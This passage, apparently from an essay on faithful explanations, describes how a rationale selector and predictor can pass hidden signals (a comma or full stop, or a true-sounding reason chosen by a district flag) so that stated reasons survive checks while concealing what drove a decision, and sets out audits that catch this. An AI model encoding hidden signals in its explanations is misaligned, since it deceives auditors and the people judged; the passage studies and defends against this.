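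The selected phrases can become a code. Developers train the two components together and reward them when the predicted rating is right. The selector can read the whole review, work out the rating, and select a comma if it is high or a full stop if it is low. The predictor learns what the punctuation means, and the system gets its ratings right. Swapping the comma for a full stop changes the prediction, so the "reason" passes the difference test, although it omits everything about the beer that led the selector to its answer.

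Mo Yu and colleagues described this failure in 2019 and added a third component that tries to predict the rating from the leftover words. They trained the selector to make that prediction fail. A selector that chooses only a comma does badly, because the third component can still predict the rating from words like "delicious". Developers can also give the selected words to a reader that wasn't trained with the selector and so can't infer the rating from a comma.

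Both remedies would miss a subtler version. Suppose a lender's selector has access to the district flag, while the component that decides receives only a written rationale. For the woman in band 3, the selector writes "modest income" if her district is flagged and "settled at her address" if it isn't. Both reasons are true and make sense to an independent reader, but the flag still determines the outcome. To catch this, an auditor should submit the same application with and without the flag and compare the rationales, which should be the same if the flag plays no part.

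Writing the reasons before the decision doesn't guarantee that they are faithful. In the study of pictures, the explanations that models wrote after answering were a better guide to which objects influenced the answers than the reasoning they wrote beforehand. It helps to restrict the decider to reasons that other people can read, and then to check how those reasons came about.

### Agencies, people and models

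The conditions for a faithful reason are the same in every case, but how to check them depends on who or what made the decision. A court can order an agency to produce its emails, and a developer can run a model thousands of times on altered files. Either method helps little with a single loan officer, whose notes and past decisions may be the only evidence available.

| Condition | Agency | Person | Model |
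|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | See whether it would accept another way of achieving its stated aim | Compare her decisions on files that differ in the stated factor | Change the stated factor, alone and in combination, and rerun the model |
| Completeness | Look for other motives in emails and drafts | Ask what she looked at, and compare her answer with her notes | Change factors that the explanation doesn't mention |
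| Prediction | Compare later decisions with the stated reason | Have a colleague use her reasons to predict her next decisions | Have readers predict its output on new cases, including unusual ones |
| Evidence | Reasons that the actual deciders adopted when they decided | Notes made while she was reading the file | A record of the calculation, or tests on the model itself |
| Independence | A court or inspector with the power to demand documents | A reviewer she can't choose, who picks files at random | An auditor whose test cases the developers haven't seen |
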